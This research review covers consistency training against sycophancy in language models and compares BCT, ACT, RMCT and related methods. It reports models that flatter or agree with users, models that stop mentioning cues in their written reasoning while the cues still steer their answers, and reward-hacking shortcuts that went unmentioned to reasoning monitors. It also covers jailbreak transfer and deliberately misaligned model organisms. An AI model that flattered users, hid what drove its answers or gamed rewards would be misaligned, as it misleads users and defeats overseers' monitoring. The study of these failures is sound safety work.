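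### The same cost in larger reasoning models

These results come from two small models that answer with one letter, so they don't show what happens when a larger model reasons first. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the training prompts contained a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that told the model to keep the user happy by agreeing, followed by a trivia question and a wrong suggestion. As in BCT, each model learned to reproduce the reasoning and answer it had given to the question alone.

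This cut the rate at which the models affirmed a false belief from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model. Agreement with users who suggested the correct answer also fell, from 91.5% to 76.3% in QwQ and from 88.9% to 50.0% in the DeepSeek model. Scores on school maths problems and MMLU did not fall by more than a point, so ordinary benchmarks would not have shown this loss.

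Tang and Khanna also trained a modified version, PACT, whose training targets begin with an acknowledgement of the pressure to agree, and they separated the questions each model could answer alone from the rest. On questions QwQ could answer alone, its agreement with correct suggestions fell only from 95% to 91%. On the others, it fell from 82% to 30%, while agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 58% to 4%. These drops of 52 and 54 points were similar to the corresponding drops in Gemma and Llama. The DeepSeek model also lost more than half of its agreement with correct suggestions on questions it couldn't answer alone. Tang and Khanna regard this as a change of policy rather than a fault, since a model without an answer of its own has no way to distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones.

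The BCT-style training also damaged behaviour unrelated to factual suggestions. QwQ followed simple formatting rules in the system prompt 74.8% of the time, down from 94.2%, and both models kept only 2 of 30 secrets when the system prompt included instructions to keep them. PACT largely prevented this damage by adding ordinary system-prompt tasks to the training data, but it did not restore the models' deference to users who were correct.

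Tang and Khanna trained probes on their models after consistency training, which the other experiments had not done. After the BCT-style training, the models had almost stopped giving in to pressure, but a linear probe could still distinguish prompts with pressure from neutral ones with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 99% before. The probe tested only whether pressure was present, not which answer the user wanted, and training on outputs does not require a model to remove either kind of information from its activations. Running the same probe after ACT would test internal invariance more directly.

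After 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on the models' own honest answers, the share of flagged answers rose only slightly, from 1.1% to 2.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 5.8% in the DeepSeek model. This was a milder test than the one Gupta and colleagues ran, which used instruction data containing other models' answers. Ten steps of training on examples of giving in brought the behaviour back, raising the share to 65.2% in QwQ and 82.5% in the DeepSeek model.

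## Cues that still work but go unmentioned, and failures that rise elsewhere

In the comparison of four methods, Gemma and Llama answered with a single letter. Many current models write out their reasoning first and sometimes mention the cue there, for example by noting that the user favours nuclear power. Developers read this reasoning to find out what influenced an answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that BCT makes models mention cues less often even when the cues still change their answers. They designed RMCT to avoid this.

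### Copying an answer that never mentions the cue

BCT trains a model to reproduce an answer to the clean prompt, so that answer can't mention the user's opinion. Suppose the user says "I believe the answer is A", and the model begins 60% of its replies to the energy question with a remark about that belief. The target answer begins with deaths from coal smoke. Openings without the remark make up the other 40%. Training increases that share, and the loss is lowest when the remark never appears.

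BCT also trains the model not to mention the cue on more questions than it trains it not to follow the cue, because the model learns to resist the cue only from questions where the cue would have changed its answer. It learns not to mention the cue from every question where it would otherwise have done so, even if its answer stays the same. If the model answers "coal" with or without the cue, for example, its two replies may differ only in the remark about the user, so that remark is the main thing left to correct.

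### Mentions of cues that changed the answer

Imran and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, which they told to reason step by step, and GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The training cue was an argument for a wrong option, presented as someone else's, with an instruction not to be biased by it. The training questions tested logic and common sense.

The test questions were much harder, drawn from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The researchers tested the same six cue types as in the comparison of four methods, so five of them were absent from training.

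For each question, they sampled one reply with the cue and one without it. They counted a switch if the model chose the cued wrong option only when the cue was present. Among the switched questions, they measured how many replies contained text that would make no sense without the cue. This restriction matters because a model that a cue no longer influences has less reason to discuss it, so a fall in mentions across all questions could be harmless.

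BCT substantially reduced mentions of the trained cue in both models, and it also reduced average mentions of the other five. In a control trained on pairs of identical clean prompts, the rate of mentions stayed close to the original model's, so fine-tuning on clean answers alone doesn't explain the drop.

The result for GPT-OSS is more worrying. BCT did not significantly reduce its average rate of switching on the five other cues, mainly because planted earlier answers became more influential, yet the model mentioned the five cues less. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, BCT instead made Llama easier to sway with arguments for a wrong option. These results suggest that BCT can make a model more vulnerable to a cue it wasn't trained on, and that the cue depends on the model and the training data.

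A reply counts as mentioning the cue even if it doesn't admit that the cue mattered. It counts if it discusses the argument and then adopts its conclusion, or if it refers to the cue so indirectly that only someone who knew about the cue would recognise the reference. Imran and colleagues point out that this lenient count probably overstates how often an ordinary monitor would notice the cue.

### Matching how often the cued answer appears

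RMCT doesn't give the model a reply to copy. It samples many replies to the cued and clean versions of a question, and measures how often each version produces the option that the cue names. Let p(x+c) and p(x) be these two rates, and let T be 1 if a particular reply to the cued prompt chooses that option and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for that reply is:

r = −(p(x+c) − p(x)) × (T − p(x+c))

Suppose the model chooses nuclear power in 40% of replies with the cue and 5% without it. A reply to the cued prompt that chooses nuclear power gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21. One that chooses coal gets −0.35 × −0.4, or +0.14. The next table shows how the rewards change with the cued rate.

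| Rate with cue | Rate without cue | Reward for cued option | Reward for other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| 10% | 5% | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 5% | +0.029 | −0.001 |

The reward is zero when the two rates are equal. If the cued rate falls below the clean rate, the reward favours the cued option, so the objective doesn't teach the model to contradict the user. The reinforcement-learning algorithm rescales the rewards within each question, so their signs matter more than their absolute sizes.

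The reward depends only on the final choice. A model that chooses coal gets the same reward whether it first writes "you may be thinking of Chernobyl" or ignores the user's remark.

RMCT reduced switching less than BCT did on the trained cue. On the other cues, it matched BCT's reduction in Llama and significantly reduced switching in GPT-OSS, where BCT had not. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any cue absent from training, and in GPT-OSS it increased the average number of mentions.

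But RMCT did significantly reduce GPT-OSS's mentions of the trained cue. Imran and colleagues warn that a reward on answers can still discourage mentions if mentions and answers are closely correlated. Suppose that, in the 40% example, the model mentions the cue in 90% of the replies that follow it and 30% of the others. Replies with a mention then receive an average reward of −0.09, and replies without one receive +0.11, although the reward doesn't depend on mentions. This may have happened in GPT-OSS. The researchers also cite Drori and colleagues (2025), who showed that training on outputs alone can make written reasoning look safer than the model's behaviour warrants.

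### Switches that happen by chance

Some of the measured fall in mentions could come from chance. Neither model answered more than 18% of the clean test questions correctly, before or after training, so many replies were probably guesses. With one reply per prompt, a model can happen to guess the cued option when the cue is present but not when it is absent, which counts as a switch even though the cue didn't cause it.

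Suppose the cue causes 30 switches and chance produces another 10. If the model mentions the cue in 24 of the first group and 2 of the second, it mentions the cue in 26 of 40 switches, or 65%. Training then reduces the switches caused by the cue to 10, and the model mentions the cue in 8 of them. With the 10 chance switches and their 2 mentions, the rate is now 10 of 20, or 50%. The measured rate has fallen by 15 points, even though the model still mentions the cue in 80% of the switches the cue causes.

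This can't easily explain the main result. In Llama, BCT and RMCT reduced switching on the untrained cues by about the same amount, but only BCT reduced mentions. In GPT-OSS, BCT reduced mentions without reducing average switching. Chance is a more plausible explanation for part of the drop on the trained cue, where BCT reduced switching most.

### Fewer questions and more sampling

RMCT needed only 64 training questions, while BCT had no significant effect on switching with fewer than about 2,000. But RMCT sampled 128 replies to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total. BCT trained on 4,096 replies, half of them to ordinary instructions. Sampling the extra replies would take a lot of compute for a large model that reasons at length.

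RMCT can also work without a clean prompt, which could help with opinions that a user reveals gradually over a long conversation. A trainer could write several versions of the conversation, each giving the user different politics, and train the model to give a particular answer at closer to the average rate in every version. Imran and colleagues describe this option but tested RMCT only with a clean prompt.

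An optional extra reward keeps the clean-prompt rate near its original value. Imran and colleagues left it out because they didn't expect that rate to drift. The reward would not make RMCT selective, but it might have limited the preference for D that Gemma developed in the later comparison, because it would penalise that preference whenever the cue named D.

### What this suggests about activation matching

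Imran and colleagues did not train any model with ACT, so they are inferring that activation matching also suppresses mentions of the cue. They argue that matching constrains these mentions because the target activations come from a prompt with no cue to mention. If the activations matched perfectly at every token, including those of the reply, the model could neither follow the cue nor mention it.

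ACT computes its loss only on the prompt, so it does not directly penalise the words of the reply and might preserve mentions of the cue better than BCT does. It might also suppress them, if attention heads that learn to ignore the cue in the prompt keep ignoring it while the model writes the reply.

A low ACT loss wouldn't be enough to answer this, because the activations could still contain information about the cue. The direct test would be to train a reasoning model with ACT and count how often it mentions the cue on questions where the cue still changes its answer.

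### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google saw models become less open about their behaviour in a setting unrelated to sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns a high score through a shortcut that doesn't do the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effects in a small run that was not part of any production model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures.

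During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have left 46 of them unmentioned, up from 11, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor reading the reasoning could still have caught most of the shortcuts, but it would have missed about four times as many as before.

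In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the loss of mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The two runs differ in a similar way to BCT and RMCT. BCT trains the reasoning directly towards text that never mentions the cue, while RMCT rewards only the final choice. The parallel is limited because BCT also trains the model towards the clean answer and usually reduces the trained cue's influence, whereas shortcuts became more common in Google's run.

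### Training on one failure and testing on others

Training against sycophancy can also affect failures unrelated to suggested answers. Gautam and colleagues trained separate versions of Gemma 3 27B against sycophancy, jailbreaks and "frustration", then tested each version on all three and on forced answer openings.

The researchers provoked frustration by rejecting each of the model's replies with neutral messages for 20 turns in a row. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for language resembling frustration, and the table gives the average over all turns on a set of maths puzzles. In a forced-opening attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and lets the model continue. The score is how often the model complies with a harmful request after the forced opening, minus how often it complies without one.

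Lower is better in every column. Sycophancy is the biased reasoning rate as a fraction of the untrained model's.

| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

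MLPCT nearly eliminated sycophancy and made forced openings less effective, but it raised the frustration score by almost a third.

Gautam and colleagues propose that training against one failure also reduces another when both need the same correction, and worsens it when they need opposite corrections. In both sycophancy and forced openings, the model should not follow context that is confident but misleading. Frustration training teaches the model to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. This would explain why jailbreak success rose from 0.49 to 0.87.

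This account fits the frustration-trained model well but fits other results in the table less well. BCT on jailbreaks greatly reduced sycophancy and frustration without reducing jailbreaks on this model. If the model had learned a correction for jailbreaks and transferred it, jailbreaks should have fallen too. The account also doesn't explain why resisting users' suggestions would make the model more frustrated when users reject its answers. Giving less weight to what the user says should, if anything, help in both cases.

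The training method may explain the rise in frustration. The sycophancy-trained model is the only one in the table that Gautam and colleagues trained by matching internal states. When they used ACT, AttCT and MLPCT to train against frustration, all three made highly frustrated replies more common than in the original model. In a version of the test that let the model issue a command to delete itself, models trained with these methods issued the command at least as often as the original. Training against frustration with BCT brought it close to zero. Training a model against sycophancy with BCT and running the same frustration test would help separate the effect of the method from that of the training data.

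Gautam and colleagues suggest that matching internal states fails on frustration because these methods match states at tokens in the prompt, while the problem develops in the model's replies. The limitation is clearer with forced openings, which come after the whole prompt. Matching therefore has nothing to correct in the earlier tokens, as when a cue is placed after the question.

Surprisingly, MLPCT on sycophancy data still helped against them. The benefit must come from changes to the attention weights that carry over to the reply. This is evidence that matching activations on the prompt can improve or worsen how a model handles later tokens.

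The score for resistance to forced openings subtracts compliance without a forced opening, so a model that has become more willing to comply in general can score better without becoming more resistant. The improvement looks real for the sycophancy-trained model, since its jailbreak rate hardly changed, but it is less certain for the frustration-trained model.

All these transfer results come from one model, and three training runs are too few to establish a general rule about which failures will improve together.

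### A persona that disappears from the answer

In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues put biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure into the prompt of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With 32 facts about a harmful figure, the untrained model adopted the figure's identity 93% of the time. They then trained the model on facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 figures, asking it questions about power and scoring the safety of its answers from 0 to 100.

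| Training | Adopts identity, harmful / benign figures | Safety score, harmful / benign figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% / 97% | 11 / 90 |
| BCT | 0% / 0% | 100 / 100 |
| ACT | 39% / 49% | 69 / 96 |
| MLPCT | 0% / 0% | 100 / 60 |

After MLPCT, the model never claimed to be any of the figures, but the biographies still seem to have influenced its answers. It scored 100 with the harmful figures and 60 with the benign ones, whereas a model that ignored the biographies would give equally safe answers with both groups. BCT's scores show no such difference. All 20 benign figures received exactly 60 after MLPCT, which may mean that the model gave the same stock answers each time.

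## Consistency training on models that are already sycophantic

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a cued prompt as it does to the clean prompt, so it can help only where the clean response is better. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods make existing good behaviour more robust but teach no new good behaviour, and that they can make a model consistently unsafe if its clean behaviour is unsafe. In their jailbreak experiments, they therefore kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when no jailbreak was added.

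### Praise that no cue triggers

Suppose a user submits an essay that deserves 5 out of 10. The table shows the marks a model gives the essay before training and after perfectly successful ACT or BCT.

| Text before the essay | Mark before training | Mark after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | 8 | 8 |
| "I'm really proud of this." | 9 | 8 |
| "I don't think this is any good." | 6 | 8 |

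A test that compares cued and clean prompts would now detect no sycophancy, even though the model still overrates the essay by 3 marks and gives the self-critical user a less accurate mark than before.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure inflated praise without comparing it to a clean prompt. They estimate how much praise a contribution warrants from its quality V and the user's expected ability E, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

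W = α σ(β₀ + β₁ (V − E))

If a reply contains an amount of praise P, the excess is max(0, P − W). The constants were fitted to human judgements of whether praise was excessive.

When users offered a contribution without asking for feedback, 7.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 29.1% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained excessive praise. Adding "What do you think?" raised these rates to 15.2% and 35.6%. If consistency training made each model reply to the longer prompt exactly as it does to the shorter one, about half of GPT-5.4's excessive praise and four-fifths of DeepSeek's would remain. This training would also teach the models to ignore a request for feedback.

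Deleting information about the user would probably not help much either. On moral questions and vague, profound-sounding statements, the models praised users at similar rates regardless of the users' expected ability. The main problem is that praise hardly depends on quality. For GPT-5.4, warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the tenth of conversations that warranted the least to 8.12 in the tenth that warranted the most, but the praise the model gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

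A trainer could instead attribute the essay to a stranger and use the model's reply as the target. This would remove any favouritism towards the user, but the mark would still be too high if the model also overrates strangers' essays. In their earlier study, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise has its own direction in the activations, so training against false agreement may not reduce praise.

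### Models made sycophantic on purpose

Africa and Mani, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (ICML 2026), tested what happens when a model is sycophantic before consistency training begins. They used "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately fine-tune to have a particular fault so they can study it under controlled conditions. The study covered 108 of these models and four kinds of fault.

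The sycophancy task comes from *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025). It involves finding the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. In the training data, users either ask for a GCD or propose one and ask whether it is right. Every proposed answer is correct, so the assistant always confirms it.

After training on this data, a small Gemma model also confirmed wrong answers more often on questions about greatest common divisors and other maths and, to a lesser extent, about capital cities and medical advice. Azarbal and colleagues counted a confirmation as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when they asked it directly.

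Africa and Mani trained their models on about 20 such examples, repeated ten times. The models then agreed with users' wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average. Unlike Azarbal and colleagues, they counted every such agreement, whether or not the model could solve the problem alone.

For ACT and BCT, they paired prompts like these:

- **Clean:** The user tells the model to apply the Euclidean algorithm and find the GCD of 56 and 21.
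- **Cued:** The user says the GCD of 56 and 21 is 14, because dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, and asks "Is this right?"

The user has stopped too early. Dividing 21 by 14 leaves 7, which divides 14 exactly, so the GCD is 7.

The next table shows the change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, with 20 runs per method and fault. "Emergent misalignment" is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning, here on risky financial advice. The spurious correlation was between mentions of ambiance and positive restaurant reviews.

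| Fault | ACT: average change | ACT: runs that improved | BCT: average change | BCT: runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 10% | +10.0 | 35% |
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 100% | −48.5 | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 | 95% |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 30% | −13.2 | 70% |

ACT made sycophancy worse in most runs, whereas it had reduced sycophancy in ordinary instruction-tuned models. Average sycophancy also rose with BCT, but the split between runs that improved and runs that didn't could easily be due to chance. Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking.

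### Possible damage from the training

These results may partly reflect damage to the models. The GCD prompts share almost no ending for ACT to match, because one ends with "56 and 21." and the other with "Is this right?" Africa and Mani write that they aligned the prompts on the "overlapping suffix". If that phrase means identical tokens, the loss covers little more than formatting marks. If it means positions counted from the end, training would push the activation for "right" towards the one for "21", which could make the model worse at understanding text in general. According to the appendix, their version of BCT also compares predictions at these prompt positions, although the main text describes ordinary training on a sampled answer.

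Benchmark scores suggest that ACT and BCT seriously damaged the models. MMLU accuracy averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 52% to 53% after the five other methods in the study. On GPQA, a science exam with four options per question, the averages were 5.0% and 1.5%. Scores so far below chance usually mean that a model has stopped giving valid answers. This evidence is uncertain because the appendix's tables conflict. One lists an average MMLU score of 24.9% for Mistral 7B over 100 runs, with almost no variation, which doesn't fit the scores above 50% for the other methods.

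Damage to the model's general abilities could help explain both main results. A model that writes garbled answers can't exploit a flawed test, so reward hacking would fall. A model that can no longer work out a GCD is less able to correct the user, so agreement with wrong answers could rise. Counting sycophancy only on problems the model can still solve alone would help separate sycophancy from lost ability.

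### Whether the clean answers carried the fault

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models, whose clean answers are usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's model organisms already agreed with users systematically, so their clean answers often contained the sycophancy that training was meant to remove.

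This explanation works for the essay example but fits the GCD pairs poorly. Their clean prompt contains no proposed answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. If the model answers 7, the target is sound, and copying it should reduce sycophancy. A faulty target can make the model's behaviour on cued prompts worse only if the fault is more common on clean prompts than on cued ones.

Two further experiments provide only indirect evidence about the explanation, because they used the five other methods instead of ACT and BCT. In these five methods, the model generates its own training answers, for example by choosing the most confident of three samples or by revising a draft, and is then fine-tuned on them.

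The first experiment compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. Averaged over the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base model and fell by 0.2 points in the tuned one. Both models had gone through the GCD training, so being sycophantic at the start was not enough to make a model more sycophantic. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects against the increase. But these figures show only the change in sycophancy, and a model that already agreed almost every time would have had little room to get worse.

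The base model also accounts for nearly all of the average increase from these methods. Sycophancy rose by an average of about 4 points across the five models in the main comparison, which is what a 19.8-point rise in the base model alone would produce. In each of the other four models, at least one method reduced sycophancy by 5 to 11 points. Africa and Mani also emphasise that sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs across all methods, but this figure doesn't distinguish runs where sycophancy rose from runs where it stayed the same.

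The second experiment was plain self-training. Each model gave its single most likely answer to each prompt and then trained on those answers, without choosing between candidates. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average. Training on a model's own answers therefore preserved its sycophancy without increasing it, so sycophantic targets alone don't explain the increase.

Africa and Mani suggest that choosing between answers causes the increase. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is sycophantic. If a method samples k answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score, S_max, then:

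P(chosen answer is sycophantic) = average of η(S_max)

Suppose each of three samples has a 60% chance of being sycophantic. If scores are unrelated to sycophancy, the chosen answer is still sycophantic 60% of the time. If sycophantic answers always score higher, the method picks one unless all three samples are free of sycophancy, so the rate rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

But when they measured η, it was nearly flat for sycophancy, so choosing the highest-scoring candidate should have made little difference. In direct comparisons, only one of the five methods increased sycophancy significantly more than plain self-training did. ACT and BCT don't choose between candidates, so this mechanism can't explain their results either.

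### Coherent and brittle faults

The study's broader hypothesis is that consistency training strengthens faults that stay the same when the prompt or the sampling changes, and weakens faults that don't. Agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works in almost any conversation, whereas reward hacking often depends on a trick that suits one particular test, so different attempts may have little in common.

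Africa and Mani compared how 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models answered the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks ranged from repeating a question to guessing test cases.

This is weak support for the hypothesis. The reward-hacking prompts include programming and games, where even a model without any fault would give more varied answers than it would to "Is this right?" Comparing two models also doesn't show how stable either model's behaviour is when its prompt changes.

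Other results are harder to fit to this explanation. The paper describes emergent misalignment as "coherent, goal-directed misbehavior", yet ACT and BCT nearly always reduced it. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the five other methods increased reward hacking by 23.0 points on average, and none of the ten runs reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently. That may be true, but a convincing test would measure how stable each fault is before training and use that to predict whether training will increase or reduce it.

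### From model organisms to deployed models

The model organisms show that consistency training isn't necessarily safe for other faults just because it reduces one. They don't show how often it would make a deployed model more sycophantic. Their sycophancy came from about 20 examples of one kind of sum, whereas a deployed model's comes from large and varied training data. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability findings from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the models. Behavioural results may also depend on the training.

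A deployed model's behaviour on prompts without user cues also varies by task. It may answer factual questions well but overrate every essay. Consistency training could then reduce sycophancy on the factual questions but leave the essay marks too high.

Consistency training can help models that were deliberately trained to have an unwanted trait but behave well on clean prompts. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah started from models trained with inoculation prompting. This technique adds to the training prompts an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, so that the model shows the trait less when the instruction is absent. The instruction can still trigger the trait, but BCT reduced this effect. When a system prompt told the models to be malicious and evil, the three original models gave misaligned answers about 60%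 of the time on average. Gautam and Shah report rates of around 11% to 17% after both kinds of training.

It is less clear whether consistency training can repair a model that starts out misaligned. The UK AI Security Institute lists this as an open question for a related method on its Alignment Project page.

Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards. The trainer could also filter the clean answers before using them as targets. For praise, the filter could be the score from Vennemeyer and colleagues, which separated excessive from acceptable praise with an AUC of 0.92 on the researchers' own judgements and 0.84 on those of two independent teachers. But the trainer would then need a standard for how much praise each piece of work deserves, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary.

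## When a user's statement is evidence

Consistency training treats every change that a user cue makes to an answer as an error. This is correct only if the cue carries no information about the right answer. If users are right more often than chance, a model that ignores them makes mistakes it could have avoided.

### How far a suggestion should move an answer

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and is calibrated, so options it rates at 30% are correct 30% of the time. A user then names the second option. Users like this one are right 60% of the time and, when wrong, pick each of the three wrong options equally often. They therefore name the second option with probability 0.6 if it is correct, and with probability 0.4/3, or about 0.133, if another option is correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the second option's starting probability by 0.6 and each of the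 others by 0.133, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

| Option | Before | Chance that the user names the second option | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.66 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

The second option rises to about 0.66. An invariant model keeps the first, which is now correct only 24% of the time.

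With K options and a user who is right with probability r, naming an option multiplies its odds against any other option by:

r (K − 1) / (1 − r)

For this user the factor is 4.5. At 25% reliability the factor is 1 and the probabilities don't change, because the user is doing no better than guessing. At 10% the suggestion lowers the option's probability from 0.3 to about 0.13. The second option overtakes the first once the user is right more than about 36% of the time. Bayes-BCT used the same rule to set its training targets.

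Invariance to the user's suggestions lowers accuracy mainly on questions where the model is unsure. Averaged over all the suggestions this user might make, a model that ignores them is right 50% of the time, one that always copies them 60%, and one that applies Bayes' rule 61%. If the model's initial probabilities had instead been 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, no suggestion from this user should change its choice. Ignoring the user would then give the best possible accuracy, 80%, and copying would lower it to 60%. The loss on unsure questions occurs even with the paired form of invariance, to which Zhao and Gordon's base-rate bound does not apply.

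The example also assumes that users' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose the second option is a common misconception, and that when the first option is correct, users who are wrong pick the second 80% of the time. The suggestion then raises the probability of the second option only to 0.49, with the first at 0.44. A user's answer is weaker evidence than their overall accuracy suggests if they are repeating a popular error or got the answer from a similar model.

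### Irrelevant cues, evidence and preferences

User cues fall into three kinds, and invariance is the right aim for only one of them.

**Irrelevant cues** should not affect the answer. "I have voted Green all my life" is not evidence about how many people nuclear power and coal have killed. A rule can also make a cue irrelevant. For example, an employer may forbid the use of applicants' race, whether or not it correlates with anything.

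**Evidential cues** are statements that give evidence about what is true. For example, a user might say, "I have taught energy engineering for twenty years, and I believe the answer is A." This is evidence for A, although in this case the evidence against A outweighs it.

When a user's preferences are part of the question, they change what the user is asking. If a user who hates crowds wants a holiday recommendation, the answer that suits the average traveller is the wrong target. We can see this without a figure for the user's reliability.

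Whether a user's statement is evidence depends on the question. The Green voter's remark is irrelevant to the question about deaths, but it matters if the user asks which party's programme would suit them.

Everyday advice often mixes a general judgement with a personal one. Jiang and colleagues count every reversal in their test as sycophantic, arguing that the topics have no correct answer and the user's preference adds no relevant information. But they also suggest that models reverse more often on personal topics because users are entitled to their own preferences there. The pooled reversal rates are consistent with this, at 31% for consumer choices and 32% for relationships, compared with 14% for civic norms.

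But the test also told models to write each reply as if to a neutral question, without mentioning the user's preference at the start. A model that reversed its verdict was therefore presenting a personal judgement as a general one. A better answer would have been "This suits you, though I wouldn't recommend it to most people", but a strict invariance objective rules that out, and the test only allowed a choice between "good" and "bad".

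### The same model under pressure and with a reference note

A test of selectivity has to measure both whether a model keeps right answers under pressure and whether it corrects wrong ones when given good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both in two-turn conversations. The model first answers a question alone. If the answer is right, the user replies "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and asks "Are you sure?" If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note supporting the correct one. The yielding rate is the share of right answers that the model abandons, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

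The test was run on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using four datasets. Before any training, three of the models abandoned between 50% and 74% of their right answers on average, while Qwen3-8B abandoned 17%. All four corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers. When the same note was presented as the user's own claim, prefixed with "I think", every model updated less often, by 7 to 15 points. So these models gave an argument less weight because it came from a user, even though most of them gave in easily to users who made no argument.

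Ma and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train the models on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure, examples of accepting evidence, or both. The table shows the changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

| Training examples | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
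| Accepting evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training only on resistance lowered the updating rate by more than the yielding rate. But the yielding rate covers only questions the model first got right, about 63% of the total, and the updating rate covers the rest. The training therefore kept the model from abandoning right answers roughly as often as it kept the model from correcting wrong ones. Training on both resistance and updating kept most of the resistance and did not reduce updating.

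The trade-off is common but not inevitable. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, training the same model only to resist pressure cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by about 10. But joint training failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Three of those seven involved Qwen, which yielded more on all four datasets even after training meant only to make it resist. Qwen yielded little to begin with, so it may have been a poor subject for this training.

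To find out why the two behaviours rise and fall together, the researchers ranked feed-forward units and attention heads by their estimated effect on each. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 units for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating, depending on the model, as were 26 to 35 of the top 50 heads. The average activation shifts caused by pressure and by evidence also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets.

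Both measurements compare the conversation with one that stopped after the first answer, so some of the overlap may be an effect of receiving any second message. A neutral follow-up would have been a useful control. Steering experiments suggest that the overlap is incomplete. Removing the shared part of the two directions before steering raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36, though for Llama-3.1 it fell from 2 to 1.

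### Users, experts and tools

The reference notes in that study were always correct. Shapira and colleagues instead held the claim fixed and varied its source. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer. To each question they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible. The sentence attributed that option to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

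Credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, though the user had somewhat more influence than an acquaintance with no credentials. When the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the option endorsed by whichever of the two seemed more trustworthy.

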